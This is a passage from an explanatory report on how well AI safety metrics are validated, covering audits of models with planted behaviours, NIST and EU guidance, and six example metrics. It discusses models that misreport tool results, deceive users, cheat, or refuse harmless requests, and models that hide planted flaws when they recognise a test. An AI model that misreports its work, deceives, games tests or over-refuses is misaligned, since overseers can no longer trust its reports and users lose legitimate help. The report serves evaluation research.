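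The calculation is also optimistic because real audits raise false alarms. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the auditor would accuse a normal model. An auditor with ten guesses can be right once and wrong nine times and still count as successful. For Kaur, the false alarm rate matters as much as the success rate. If one method works on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, and another works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, five failed attacks by the first provide less evidence of safety than one failed attack by the second. A better benchmark would include models with no planted behaviour.

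Planted faults can also test a metric directly, as when Jose and Stastny's models scored worse for misalignment after learning to cheat. However, researchers can only plant flaws that someone has thought of, and a model that hides its flaws because it recognises a test may be much harder to catch than one trained not to confess. Finding planted faults is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement for an audit. If a method often misses known flaws, it provides little reassurance when it finds no unknown ones.

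### What official guidance asks for

The main official guidance in the United States and Europe favours documentation and limited claims over a ban on unvalidated metrics. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls the practices preliminary. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) explains that the draft asks evaluators to record what a benchmark measures and whether it measures the target directly or by proxy. It also asks them to report uncertainty and avoid generalising beyond the benchmark's scope.

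Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft pays too little attention to reliability. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models as agents, usually running each task five times. A 70% average score doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time, which a developer could fix or avoid, or different tasks each time. The researchers recommend also reporting how much results vary between runs and how severe the worst failures are. They also found that wrong answer keys in one customer-service benchmark made agents look overconfident, because confident correct answers were counted as errors.

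In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, published more specific advice. Its *Best Practice* (2026) asks evaluators to state whether a benchmark measures a construct directly, is conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome, and to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily. These would be good rules for safety suites, but the document excludes refusal tests, agent tests and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it does not formally cover most of the metrics in a suite like Petri.

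The European Union comes closest to requiring validation. The Safety and Security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the most advanced models. According to the International Network, the chapter's third appendix requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity usually means that a result comes from what the test was meant to vary rather than from a flaw in the procedure. External validity means the result also holds under real conditions.

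CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's obligations, however, are binding, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

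External validity will be hard to demonstrate for the most serious risks. NIST lists, as a question that needs research, how well tests before release predict risks after release. A developer can check a forecast of how often a model invents facts against what happens in production, but has no comparable outcome for checking a test of catastrophic misuse. Regulators could reasonably ask for such tests to come with results on planted faults and an explicit statement of what remains unknown.

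### Six metrics and what they can support

Suppose a developer is about to release a chat assistant that can use tools, and its evaluation suite includes the six metrics below. The last column gives the most demanding use of each metric the evidence supports.

| Metric | Main evidence | Most demanding use |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rate of misreported tool results | Close to the production rate for GPT-5.4 | Release decision |
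| Failures on 520 requests for help with biological weapons | No failures would still allow a rate of up to 0.57% on such prompts | Release decision, but only to block a release |
| OR-Bench, refusal of harmless requests | Agrees with similar tests and differs from capability tests | Comparison between models |
| HarmBench overall score | Mixes refusal with memorised copyright text | Further investigation |
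| BBQ accuracy | Ranks models much as reasoning tests do | Further investigation |
| Petri's average score for deception | Depends on the mix of scenarios, with no published check against production rates | Further investigation |

Suppose the simulation forecasts 198 misreported tool results per 100,000 replies, as it did for GPT-5.4, and the developer has set a limit of 400 in advance. If the forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, the median error in OpenAI's study, the true rate could be as high as 297. That is below the limit, so the forecast can support the release as far as this behaviour is concerned. But half of the errors were larger, and the one for calculator hacking was far larger, so the developer should measure the production rate soon after release. It should also have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, and it would need evidence that its own simulation is as accurate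 as OpenAI's.

The biological weapons test can only count against the release. If the model gives dangerous help and an expert confirms it, the developer has good reason to delay, even though one case is weak evidence about the failure rate. If all 520 replies are harmless, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 200, which would be unacceptable for this kind of harm. To justify release, the developer would need other evidence, such as the results of attacks by experts who have shown they can usually break a model known to be dangerous.

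OR-Bench can support the claim that one model refuses more harmless test requests than another, if the difference is larger than the variation between runs. A buyer should read its results alongside those of a refusal benchmark. The evidence does not show how often real customers will meet an unnecessary refusal, so the developer should not make claims about that rate.

Leaving out the copyright items could move the HarmBench score up a level. Stewart and colleagues argue that a score should be shown to measure a single attribute before anyone uses it to compare models. Without those items, the score would probably be good enough for a rough comparison of how readily models refuse. For BBQ accuracy, the developer could instead check whether the wrong answers follow stereotypes and report BBQ's separate bias score, which would need its own validation.

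If Petri's average deception score rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the developer should first check that the scenarios, auditor and judge have not changed, then read the transcripts with the highest scores. The rise might come from a judge's mistake or a few unrealistic scenarios. But if a transcript shows the model deceiving a user in a way that could plausibly happen in practice, it may be enough to delay the release, even though the higher average alone was not.

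The developer could publish all six results but give some more prominence than others. The system card's summary would contain the simulated rate with its limit, any confirmed dangerous failure, and the OR-Bench comparison with its margin of error. The other scores would go in an appendix with their labels, so that outside researchers could test them. The summary would also have to state that a clean result on biological weapons did not show the model to be safe, since readers might otherwise assume that it did.
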